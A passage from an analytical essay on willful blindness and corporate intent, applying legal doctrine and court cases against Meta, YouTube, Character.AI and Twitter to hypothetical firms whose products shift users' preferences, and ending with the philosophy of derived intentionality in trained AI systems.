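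The classic American case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car across the border into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he hadn't known about the drugs, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it so that he would have an excuse if caught. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict Jewell even if they believed him, if his ignorance resulted entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four.

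The majority gave two separate reasons, that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge and that people ordinarily say they know things they aren't completely certain of. Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code follows the second. Under this rule, a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes that it doesn't exist. The rule does not mention avoidance, so a driver who is nearly sure about the marijuana knows about it whether or not he had a chance to look.

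Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, dissented, partly because the jury instruction left out both the high-probability requirement and the exception for honest belief. He imagined a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside and still be completely innocent.

The Supreme Court, with Kennedy now on it, set out its own test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers for the American market. Eight of the nine justices held that a jury could find Pentalpha willfully blind to the patent. They named two requirements:

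1. The defendant believes that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had applied a weaker test, requiring only that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court found this test too loose because a known risk needn't be a high probability, and a person can be indifferent to a risk without making any effort to stay ignorant.

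These two requirements exclude negligence and recklessness. A negligent manager should have realised that version B might change people's friendships, but didn't. A reckless one sees a substantial risk that it will and launches anyway. Neither can "almost be said" to know, a phrase the Court adapted from the legal scholar Glanville Williams. The head of product at Firm 4 can, because he already thought the answer was very likely yes and took steps to keep anyone from confirming it. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, has the same two parts, and under it jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish". Prosecutors needn't show that the defendant avoided the truth in order to have a legal defence.

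### Is it as bad as knowing?

The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch examines the first of the two reasons in *Jewell* in his book *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves, within reason, before they do things that may harm others. Willful ignorance is sometimes as culpable as knowledge, but not always, because in his view it depends on how seriously the person breached that duty.

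This explains why some cases of willful blindness seem worse than others. If a courier could have looked in the compartment in ten seconds at no risk, his failure to look is hard to distinguish from not caring what was there. If he had reason to think that Ray would shoot him for looking, his failure is much easier to forgive. According to the notes to the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the judge in a later smuggling case could have told the jury that the driver did not act deliberately if she failed to investigate out of concern for her safety.

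Kennedy gave a harder example when he dissented again in *Global-Tech*. One lawyer knowingly lets his client lie to the court, while another takes care never to learn whether his client is lying. Kennedy thought it far from obvious that they are equally to blame, and cited scholars who think the blame depends on why the person stayed ignorant. The second lawyer can say he was protecting his client's right to a defence. Firm 4 might say it cancelled a survey about loneliness to protect users' privacy, but the email rules out that explanation.

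In *Jewell*, Kennedy gave the main objection to an argument like Sarch's. When a statute requires knowledge, he wrote, judges can't substitute another state of mind, even one they consider equally blameworthy. Sarch doesn't claim that the ignorant person really knows. His subtitle is *Why the Law Pretends We Know What We Don't*, and he defends the pretence by arguing that the law uses states of mind to grade culpability, so equal culpability can justify equal treatment.

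That may be a good defence of a rule of criminal law, but it works less well for a definition of manipulation. If manipulating people means *knowingly* doing something to them, then acting in deliberate ignorance isn't manipulation, even if it is just as bad. The Model Penal Code's approach avoids this difficulty by widening the idea of knowledge instead of offering a substitute for it, and Kennedy preferred it for that reason.

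### What Firm 4 counts as knowing

The head of product meets the first requirement if he thought the shift very likely, though the Supreme Court gave no figure for what counts as a high probability. If he had put the chance at one in five, cancelling the survey would have been reckless at most. He meets the second requirement because of the reason he gave in the email. If he had cancelled the survey to save money, he would have acted deliberately, but not to avoid learning the truth.

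It matters that the same man had the suspicion and cut the survey. If the support manager had kept her suspicion to herself, and a finance team that knew nothing about it had cut the survey from the budget, nobody would have been willfully blind. To find the firm willfully blind, a court would have to combine one employee's suspicion with another's decision, which courts have mostly refused to do. Firm 1 is even further from willful blindness. Its people suspected nothing, like the child with the package, and they also never made a decision comparable to the child's choice to leave it wrapped.

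Section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, however, applies to the existence of a fact, such as marijuana in a car. For the results of an action, the Code requires the stricter standard of practical certainty. "Version B changes whom people confide in" describes a fact about a product, but "launching version B will change about 60,000 people" describes a result. Someone who thinks the first is 85% likely can hardly be practically certain of the second. Prosecutors would naturally choose the first description and the firm's lawyers the second. The prosecutors' description fits better once version B has been running for a while, because the changes in its earlier users are then facts too.

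Even if the prosecutors' description is right, Firm 4 can't count as knowing more than the survey would have shown. This puts it in the same position as Firm 2, and the doctrine can't treat it as knowing what Firm 3 learned from the filter test.

Willful blindness also can't give Firm 4 a purpose. In *Jewell*, one charge required both that Jewell knew he possessed a controlled substance and that he intended to distribute it. All thirteen judges agreed that the government had to prove the intent separately, so willful blindness could supply only the knowledge. The same limit applies to criteria for manipulation. If knowing about the effect is enough, Firm 4's email is no defense. If the effect has to be the firm's end or its chosen means, proving willful blindness does nothing to show that it was. And if recklessness is enough, as on Baron's theory, the doctrine is unnecessary, because Firm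 4 consciously disregarded the risk whether or not it cancelled anything.

People can intend things they are unsure of, though Kennedy wondered how anyone could intend to distribute something without knowing that he had it. A courier who takes money to deliver a car may well intend to deliver whatever is inside. Duff's account of intention allows for this, since it requires only that a person want a result and believe the action *might* produce it. So if the head of product hoped that the shift was causing the extra return visits, and launched version B partly for that reason, he intended the shift while only suspecting it. His hope makes the shift intended, and would have done so even if the survey had gone ahead. If he only wanted to avoid trouble, he would have been delighted to get a 43% return rate with nobody's friendships affected, and the shift was a side effect he refused to investigate.

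The cancellation may still be *evidence* of purpose. If the email had gone on, "They'd make us fix it, and there go the return numbers," it would show that he thought the shift was causing the return visits and wanted to keep it for that reason. The actual email fits that explanation and fear of a scandal equally well.

### A company that measures everything else

Most firms will never have an email like that. More often, a company tracks hundreds of things its users do but has never tried to find out whether the product changes what they want, and it has no record of why it hasn't.

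*Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions, but a deliberate omission seems to qualify, so never planning a survey can count as willful blindness, as cancelling one can. The most damaging evidence against Pentalpha was that it didn't tell its lawyer about the copying. Pentalpha wasn't careless about facts in general, since its president testified that it did market research and gathered as much information as it could. The Court could think of no motive for withholding the information from the lawyer except plausible deniability. Williams, whom the majority in *Jewell* quoted, also counted a person as willfully blind if he has suspicions and deliberately makes no further enquiries because he wants to remain ignorant. In the traditional example, an innkeeper believes that his guests are gambling in the back room and arranges never to go in.

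Never building the measurement can count as knowing, but only if someone who strongly suspected a shift in users' preferences decided against measuring it in order not to know. An absence of data doesn't prove such a decision, and there is an innocent explanation for why companies usually measure engagement but not preference shifts. Server logs provide watch time and return visits with almost no extra work, whereas detecting a preference shift requires the company to ask people what they want, ask again months later, and compare their answers with those of people who had a different version. This explanation is weaker if the company already runs such surveys. If Firm 1 asked its users fifty questions every quarter about satisfaction, mood and trust, and a manager struck out the only one about friends, we would want to know why.

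A company can also run the survey but make it too small to reliably detect a problem. To detect a rise from 10% to 16% four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, Firm 4 would need to ask roughly 490 users of each version. If it asked 100 of each, it would miss the rise about three times in four. The head of product could then truthfully report that a survey had found no significant effect. If he had chosen the sample size for that reason, he would be as willfully blind as if he had cancelled the survey, and much harder to catch.

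### Project Mercury

In 2020, researchers at Meta, Facebook's owner, worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of people who stopped using Facebook, code-named Project Mercury. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes what American school districts said about the study that November in a brief against Meta and other platforms, apparently the *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). According to internal Meta documents cited in the brief, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

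The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. A staff researcher allegedly insisted that the study did "show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The brief also says that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

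Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In posts that Legal Reader quotes, he said the researchers had designed the study to overcome "expectation effects", but an initial pilot showed that it couldn't. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*, he said the pilot found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

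Expectation effects are a problem for this kind of study. Researchers in a drug trial can give half the patients a dummy pill, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. If they have read that Facebook makes people miserable, they may report feeling better because they expect to. The remark about the "media narrative", which sounds like an excuse in the brief, may even have been a clumsy way of making this point. But a flaw in a pilot is usually a reason to redesign the study, and expectations may explain only part of the improvement. The underlying documents weren't public when the brief became news, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, so outsiders couldn't check which account they supported.

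The school districts mainly allege that Meta had the result, understood it and hid it. Fast Company quotes their claim that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew", which makes sense only if Meta knew something. Tennessee has made a similar case against Meta in its own state court. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports the state's argument that Meta's employees had learned of the harm from its systematic research and that the public "warning never came".

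Willful blindness would be a fallback argument. If a jury accepted Stone's view that the pilot established nothing, Meta would not have known, and the question would be whether its managers still thought harm highly probable and ended the project to avoid confirming it. The Ninth Circuit's notes allow prosecutors to argue both actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance to a jury, even though the two exclude each other. But Stone's explanation, if true, would also rebut the charge of willful blindness, because it gives another reason for stopping.

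Both charges could also be true, each about a different fact. Meta had the pilot's result, so it couldn't be blind to that. The cancelled stages might have shown how large the effect was and whether it would appear again in a better-designed study. If the school districts are right, Meta resembles a Firm 2 that has seen an effect and declines to run the next test more than Firm 4, which stopped before it had any result.

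Later evidence suggests that at least one researcher regarded the matter as settled. MLex (2026) reports that the Tennessee jury saw a 2022 internal chat in which Thomas Wynter, a senior researcher, referred to "deprivation studies" that "show wellbeing gains" from not using Meta's products. Wynter was a critic of the company's legal strategy, and the quoted message doesn't identify the studies. A gain in well-being is also different from a change in preferences. Project Mercury measured how people felt during a week away from Facebook. To learn whether Facebook had changed what they wanted, Meta would have needed to ask them something else, such as how much they still wanted to go back and whether that faded with time.

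### The firm that looks is worse off

The jury saw Wynter's chats because he wrote them down at work. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the American states suing Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and communications, which they obtained through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A company that had never hired researchers like Wynter would have had much less to hand over.

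The invented firms have the same problem. Firm 1, which asked nothing, has the best defence, while Firm 3, which ran the most careful experiment of the four, produced the best evidence of a purpose. Lawyers who foresaw this might have advised Firm 3 against the filter test. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a firm no longer benefits from cancelling a survey once someone strongly suspects the answer. It still benefits from never coming to suspect it, and the doctrine may increase that benefit, because a firm that wants to be safe now has to avoid suspicion as well as knowledge.

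The argument at Meta has been more about whether to keep research secret than about whether to do it. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a high-ranking data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because he had seen during a famous leak how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented". He has a point, since a chart from an exploratory study can look damning out of context. But secrecy has drawbacks too, and at the same trial a former researcher accused the company of unethically suppressing and interfering with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

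One remedy would be to stop plaintiffs from using a company's safety research against it. American courts already generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, partly because companies might otherwise leave dangerous products unrepaired. But excluding all safety research would also exclude Firm 3's filter test, which is the evidence an intent-based criterion most needs. A better rule would protect only firms that act on what they find. Firm 3's test then couldn't be used against it, as long as it installed the filter afterwards.

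A duty to test takes the opposite approach by making ignorance itself a breach. Firm 1 could no longer profit from not asking, and a court wouldn't have to work out why the head of product at Firm 4 cancelled the survey. Meta's August 2026 settlement with more than fifty state and territorial attorneys general goes partway toward such a duty. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta, which admitted no wrongdoing, must accept an independent auditor with access to its staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The California Attorney General's Office adds that the auditor will report regularly and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

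The auditor's job is to check the protections for teenagers that Meta has promised, such as limits on night-time use, and, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026), whether they work. This is narrower than a duty to find out what the product does to people. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but Bansal and Hendrix note that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise non-binding. They also quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who says the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Staff also have another reason not to write internal documents, since the auditor can read all of them.

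News Anyway reports that the settlement also sets up an independent foundation to research teenagers' well-being. This could ease the disincentive, because outside researchers don't have to worry about creating evidence against their employer. How much they can learn will depend on whether Meta lets them run randomised trials on its platforms.

A duty to test would have to specify the question, the comparison group and the number of people, or firms could meet it with a survey of 100 users. It would also have to require more than a survey, because a survey would only put Firms 1 and 4 in Firm 2's position. To learn whether they were profiting from the shift, those two firms would have to run something like Firm 3's filter test.

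## What have courts found about firms that designed for engagement?

Few plaintiffs find an email as revealing as the one at Firm 4, but many don't need one. A civil jury decides only whether the defendant had the state of mind that the claim requires, and some claims require none. A verdict against a company therefore establishes only the least culpable state of mind that would have supported it, even if the lawyers alleged something much worse. The questions on the verdict form are a better guide to what the jury found than the headlines are.

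### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff in the first social media addiction case to reach a jury, known in court papers as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. In 2023 she sued their owners, Google and Meta, along with TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed for her compulsive use: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters. She said this use contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she told the jury she had spent all day on social media and got a "rush" from likes and notifications.

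If her account is right, she had a preference shift. A lasting craving for an app that comes from using it is a change in what an addict wants, even if she wishes she could stop.

Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents from Meta. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, children of 11 were four times more likely to come back to Instagram than to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users and tracked whether they came back. But Firm 1 also wants people to come back, and it never thought of changing them. To show more, a document would have to reveal what Meta's staff believed about why the children returned. Crowell & Moring say there were such documents,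 in which executives at both companies discussed their products' addictive effects on children. That would put the companies at least in Firm 2's position.

On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. Daily Journal reports that the jurors voted 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages. Nine of twelve votes are enough in a California civil case.

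### Negligence and failure to warn

Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta has seven questions. The first two are whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without considering the danger.

The other five questions concern the failure to warn. One is whether Meta knew or reasonably should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way. The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, and gave the same answers on the court's form for YouTube.

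A yes to that question doesn't show whether the jurors found that the companies knew of the danger or only that they should have known. Duffy (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, reported for CNN that the jury found the companies "knew their design was dangerous", and the law firm Hollingsworth LLP describes the finding in much the same way. But jurors can also answer yes when a company didn't know, so Firm 1 could lose on this question if a reasonable developer would have read the published research and run a survey.

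News reports said the companies were accused of intentionally addicting K.G.M. Neither form contains a question about whether they did, or the word "addiction".

### Malice, oppression or fraud

On a further *Verdict Form*, on damages, the jurors found that K.G.M. had proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Section 3294 of California's Civil Code gives these words special meanings, so the finding does not necessarily mean that the companies intended to hurt her.

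Malice can mean either conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury or "despicable conduct" carried on with "a willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". Oppression is despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship, and it too requires only conscious disregard, in this case of the person's rights. Fraud is more demanding, because the defendant must deceive someone about a fact it knows, or conceal it, intending to injure that person or deprive them of property or legal rights. The verdict form joined the three with "or", and the jurors didn't have to specify which they had found. Crowell & Moring's summary nevertheless reports that they found the companies "malicious, fraudulent, and oppressive".

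So the finding may mean only conscious disregard. California's best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the problem, and its managers put off repairs that would have cost a few dollars a car. In 1981 an appeals court upheld punitive damages against the company, though nobody supposed that Ford wanted to hurt its customers.

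Conscious disregard still requires more than the failure-to-warn questions did, because a company can't consciously disregard a danger it has never thought of. Duffy's "knew" is therefore defensible if it means awareness of a risk and rests on the punitive finding. Firm 1 would escape punitive damages, but the other three firms might not if a jury thought that the shift was a serious enough harm and that launching version B anyway was despicable. Section 3294 doesn't require a jury to distinguish Firm 3, which relied on the shift, from Firm 2, which only knew about it.

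The word "despicable" is also a reason for caution, because jurors applying it are partly making a moral judgement about how bad the conduct was. As with Knobe's chairman, it would be circular to infer from the verdict that the companies intended to manipulate children, and then cite that intention to show how wrong they were.

Under section 3294, a corporate employer pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was guilty of the malice, oppression or fraud, or authorised or ratified it. This is much closer to the English requirement of a directing mind than to the broad American rule that a company is liable for what its employees do. It would probably protect the divided firm, whose chief executive saw one line in a weekly report. K.G.M.'s lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in person, and both are senior enough for their knowledge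 to count.

### The judge's ruling and the appeals

In June 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by K.G.M.'s law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her ruling. She found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". This wording nearly matches the definition of the second kind of malice, which requires no intent to injure. She also cited evidence that Google's YouTube had put its profits ahead of minors' safety.

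MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes Judge Kuhl as writing that YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". This describes what the features do, but it doesn't settle whether anyone at YouTube chose them because they were addictive or chose them for the engagement and accepted the addiction. On the motion to set the verdict aside, she had to decide only whether the evidence could support the jury's findings.

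Meta and YouTube both appealed the jury verdict in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### Did the apps cause the harm?

The companies' main factual argument was that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes. They pointed to her family history, learning disabilities and difficulties at home and at school, and said she had turned to their platforms to cope. A Meta spokesperson told CBS News that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. One former therapist, Victoria Burke, testified that what happened on the platforms could "make or break her mood".

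Firm 2 has the same difficulty telling cause from result in its data. The difficulty is worse for a single person, because nobody can observe the childhood K.G.M. would have had without Instagram. She had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the jurors could accept the evidence about family history and learning disabilities and still find for her. That seems a fair rule for compensating one person, but it makes the verdict weak evidence of what engagement-driven design does to people in general. Experiments on many users are better evidence of that, even disputed ones such as Meta's Project Mercury.

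The argument also bears on the companies' state of mind. A company may sincerely believe that unhappy teenagers come to it for relief, not that it makes them unhappy. If it is certain of this, it isn't consciously disregarding a risk. But if its own researchers have told it that it may be wrong, it is aware of a risk, which is enough for conscious disregard.

### Paint drying

The companies also relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided Section 230 by suing over the design of the apps instead of the posts. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, who calls Meta a terrible company, argues that the design can't be separated from the posts. He imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay,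 notifications and recommendations, on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted to it, he says, so the features do harm only through the content, and suing over them is a way of suing over the content. He also quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory". If they are right, any website that sorts its posts could face a similar lawsuit, including a small forum that shows the newest first.

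According to Insurance Journal (2026), Kuhl answered that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices and that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content. But telling jurors to separate design from content doesn't prove that the two can be separated. A better reply is that Masnick's example shows only that content is necessary for the harm. A slot machine that never paid out would hook nobody, but its maker still decides how often it pays and how long the lights flash.

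This reply works well for autoplay and notifications, which a company could change while leaving every post available. It works less well for recommendations, because a recommender's design affects people only through the content it selects. Masnick's point about recommendations is fair, but it concerns immunity, not intent. Although users wrote the angry posts that Facebook's 2018 ranking change promoted, Facebook chose the points system that promoted them. Even if a court held that Section 230 fully protects such a choice, the ruling would not change the purposes of the people who made it.

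### New Mexico

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating consumer protection law. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023 after an undercover investigation into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram. Crowell & Moring report that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, which works out at 75,000 violations. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, say that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for young users. Good Morning America reports that Meta had knowingly concealed information about child sexual exploitation.

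This finding involves a more culpable state of mind than negligence. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements that a business makes knowingly, and the state can collect these penalties only for willful violations. But the finding is that Meta knew it was giving the public a false picture, and a company can lie about a danger it would gladly eliminate. If Firms 2 and 3 both advertised that version B has no effect on friendships, both would be lying, but the lie would not be evidence of which firm relied on the effect.

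In August, after a second phase held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance, an old legal category that covers blocked roads and polluted rivers. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat the harm. He compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution doesn't stay on its own land (quoted in Hay et al.). Meta, which had argued that it hadn't interfered with any public right, such as the right to clean air or water, said it would appeal.

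A factory owner can be responsible for dirty air without wanting it, so Biedscheid's comparison fits a company that tolerates a side effect at least as well as one that relies on it.

His order limits how much teenagers in New Mexico can use Facebook and Instagram each month and restricts notifications. But KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he couldn't order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. The Los Angeles jury had just awarded damages partly over those same features. The two rulings concern different remedies, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

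### The cases that settled

No other plaintiff in the Los Angeles group of cases had obtained a verdict by early November 2026. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with a plaintiff known as R.K.C. before an August trial, and that R.K.C. then dropped the claims against Meta. It also reports that all four companies settled with two more teenagers. Snap was the last to do so, on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The first school district due for trial also settled with every company, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), and Meta's August settlement with the state attorneys general could cost it $18 billion.

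None of this establishes what anyone at the companies knew or intended. People close to Meta told the news agency AFP that the company had settled the latest case for business reasons. One such reason is that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents private. A court would look in those documents for something like Firm 3's filter test.

### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on the app Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her complaint, which was largely about design, alleged that the company had made its chatbots seem human, let them pass themselves off as real people and even as a therapist, and marketed the app to children without adequate safeguards. It also alleged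 what amounts to a preference shift, that Sewell had ended up not wanting to live outside the world of the app.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product, at least for claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

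Masnick's objection is much weaker here because the company's own model generated the replies Sewell read, even if a user wrote the character's description.

Conway's ruling gives little guidance on intent, however, because she was deciding whether Garcia's claims could proceed if her allegations were true, and made no findings about what the company had done. The product liability claims she allowed don't require a guilty state of mind. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires intent or recklessness. But it also requires outrageous conduct, so the dismissal doesn't clear the company of intent or recklessness. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and no jury heard the evidence.

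Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, because Garcia had alleged that Google actually knew about the danger. The Supreme Court has been most sceptical of inferring a company's guilt from its algorithm when the claim is aiding and abetting.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh*

On New Year's Day 2017, a gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers anyone who aids and abets an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms, had done too little to remove it, and had recommended its posts and videos to people likely to be interested.

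In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted an ISIS attack that killed their relative. The companies' recommendation algorithms matched users with whatever they were likely to look at, and the family hadn't alleged that ISIS received special treatment. The Court described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with everyone else. A company aids and abets a wrong only if it takes part consciously and culpably, and general knowledge that some users are terrorists doesn't meet that standard.

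The ruling weakens the argument that an engagement objective alone supplies intent. The companies had built systems that promoted whatever held people's attention, and they knew in general terms that some of it was vile, but all nine justices declined to treat this as taking part in the wrongdoing. This reasoning supports the view that Firm 1 doesn't intend every way its return rate might rise merely because it doesn't care how the rate rises.

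Twitter v. Taamneh is less helpful to a firm that has measured its own effect. Alassaf's family sued the companies over a murder that someone else had planned and committed. K.G.M. sued Meta and YouTube over what their own products had done to her, and she had to prove only negligence. Version B also changes its users' preferences without any third party's involvement. Firm 3 knows much more than that some users may come to harm, since it has measured how many more of them the assistant changes and how many additional return visits result.

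Suppose Twitter had discovered that people drawn into ISIS propaganda came back twice as often, and had switched off a working filter to keep them. The algorithm would still have treated every post alike, but it would be hard to keep calling the company passive, and the family would have had a much better argument that Twitter was taking part.

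## Does a trained system inherit its developer's intent?

The courts in these cases considered what the companies knew and meant to do, not whether Instagram or Twitter's recommender intended anything. But the system does the day-to-day influencing, and an intent-based criterion might require intent in whatever does the influencing. If a firm's intent passed into the system it trained, version B could meet that requirement without plans of its own.

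Suppose, to make the strongest case for this idea, that a founder wants her users to drift away from their friends, expects this to harm them, and keeps her plan secret. She trains version B to bring this about, and it works. She is a manipulator by almost any definition. A year later she sells the company to people who don't know about the plan and leave version B unchanged. It continues to influence users in the same way. Either it inherited her intent and is still trying to separate them from their friends, or nobody intends that influence any more.

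### Being about something and intending it

Some of the idea's appeal comes from the misleading word "intentionality." Philosophers use it to mean aboutness, the way a thought, a sentence or a picture is about something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the concept with the question of what makes a thought about horses and not sheep. Intending is only one of the states that have this feature. A woman's fear of a flood is about a flood, but she doesn't intend one. So even if a system has intentionality in the fullest sense, it may not intend anything.

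The American philosopher John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), separates three ways of talking about intentionality, using thirst as his example:

- "I am thirsty" reports a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality.
- "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. The lawn is dry, and a person that short of water would be thirsty. This is as-if intentionality, which Searle says is not a kind of intentionality at all.
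- A French sentence can literally mean "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. The same string of letters could have meant something else, or nothing. This is derived intentionality.

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar distinction between "original" and "derivative" intentionality. A thing's intentionality is derivative if it has it only because something that already had intentionality conferred it. Haugeland's definition concerns only where intentionality comes from, whereas Searle adds that intrinsic intentionality is part of the biology of humans and some animals. Daniel Dennett, who rejects the distinction, illustrates it with an encyclopedia. On the ordinary view, an encyclopedia gets its meaning from the people who made it and use it. The same is true of the answers if someone loads it into a computer that responds to typed questions, even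 if a naive user thinks she is talking to a person.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality to language models. It bases its definitions on Searle's but takes no position on what intrinsic intentionality is made of. It defines derived intentionality as aboutness that outside agents, users or interpretive practices attribute to a system.

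Version B's sentences seem to have derived intentionality. If it writes "You can tell me anything", the words mean what they do because of how English speakers use them. The founder never saw the sentence and contributed almost nothing to its meaning. Saying that version B "wants" people back is figurative, like saying a lawn is thirsty, unless version B has some state of its own that makes it literally true. The founder's wishes can't make it literally true.

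Some philosophers deny that a model's sentences have even derived meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words need the right kind of intention behind them, and that language models have none. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had suggested that a very slight intention might be enough, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has clearly shown that models can't have it. The 2025 paper replies that speakers often need more specific intentions to settle what an ambiguous word refers to. I find its conclusion hard to accept for a sentence like "The form is due on 31 January", which a user can understand, act on and discover to be false. But if the paper is right, a system needs intentions before its words can mean anything, so we can't use the meaning of its words to show that it inherited an intention.

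### The shopping list

A woman writes a shopping list of milk, eggs and bread. The list refers to those items, and she can check her shopping against it, but the list itself has no intention of buying them.

Searle's theory of language helps to explain how the list can share the content of the woman's intention without having the intention itself. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditions of satisfaction of a speech act derive from those of the matching psychological state. Her intention and the list are therefore both satisfied when she has bought the milk. Her intention also gets her to put on her coat and to try another shop if the first is shut, which the list doesn't do. She would still intend to buy milk if she lost the list, and the list would still be about milk if she died and nobody intended to buy any.

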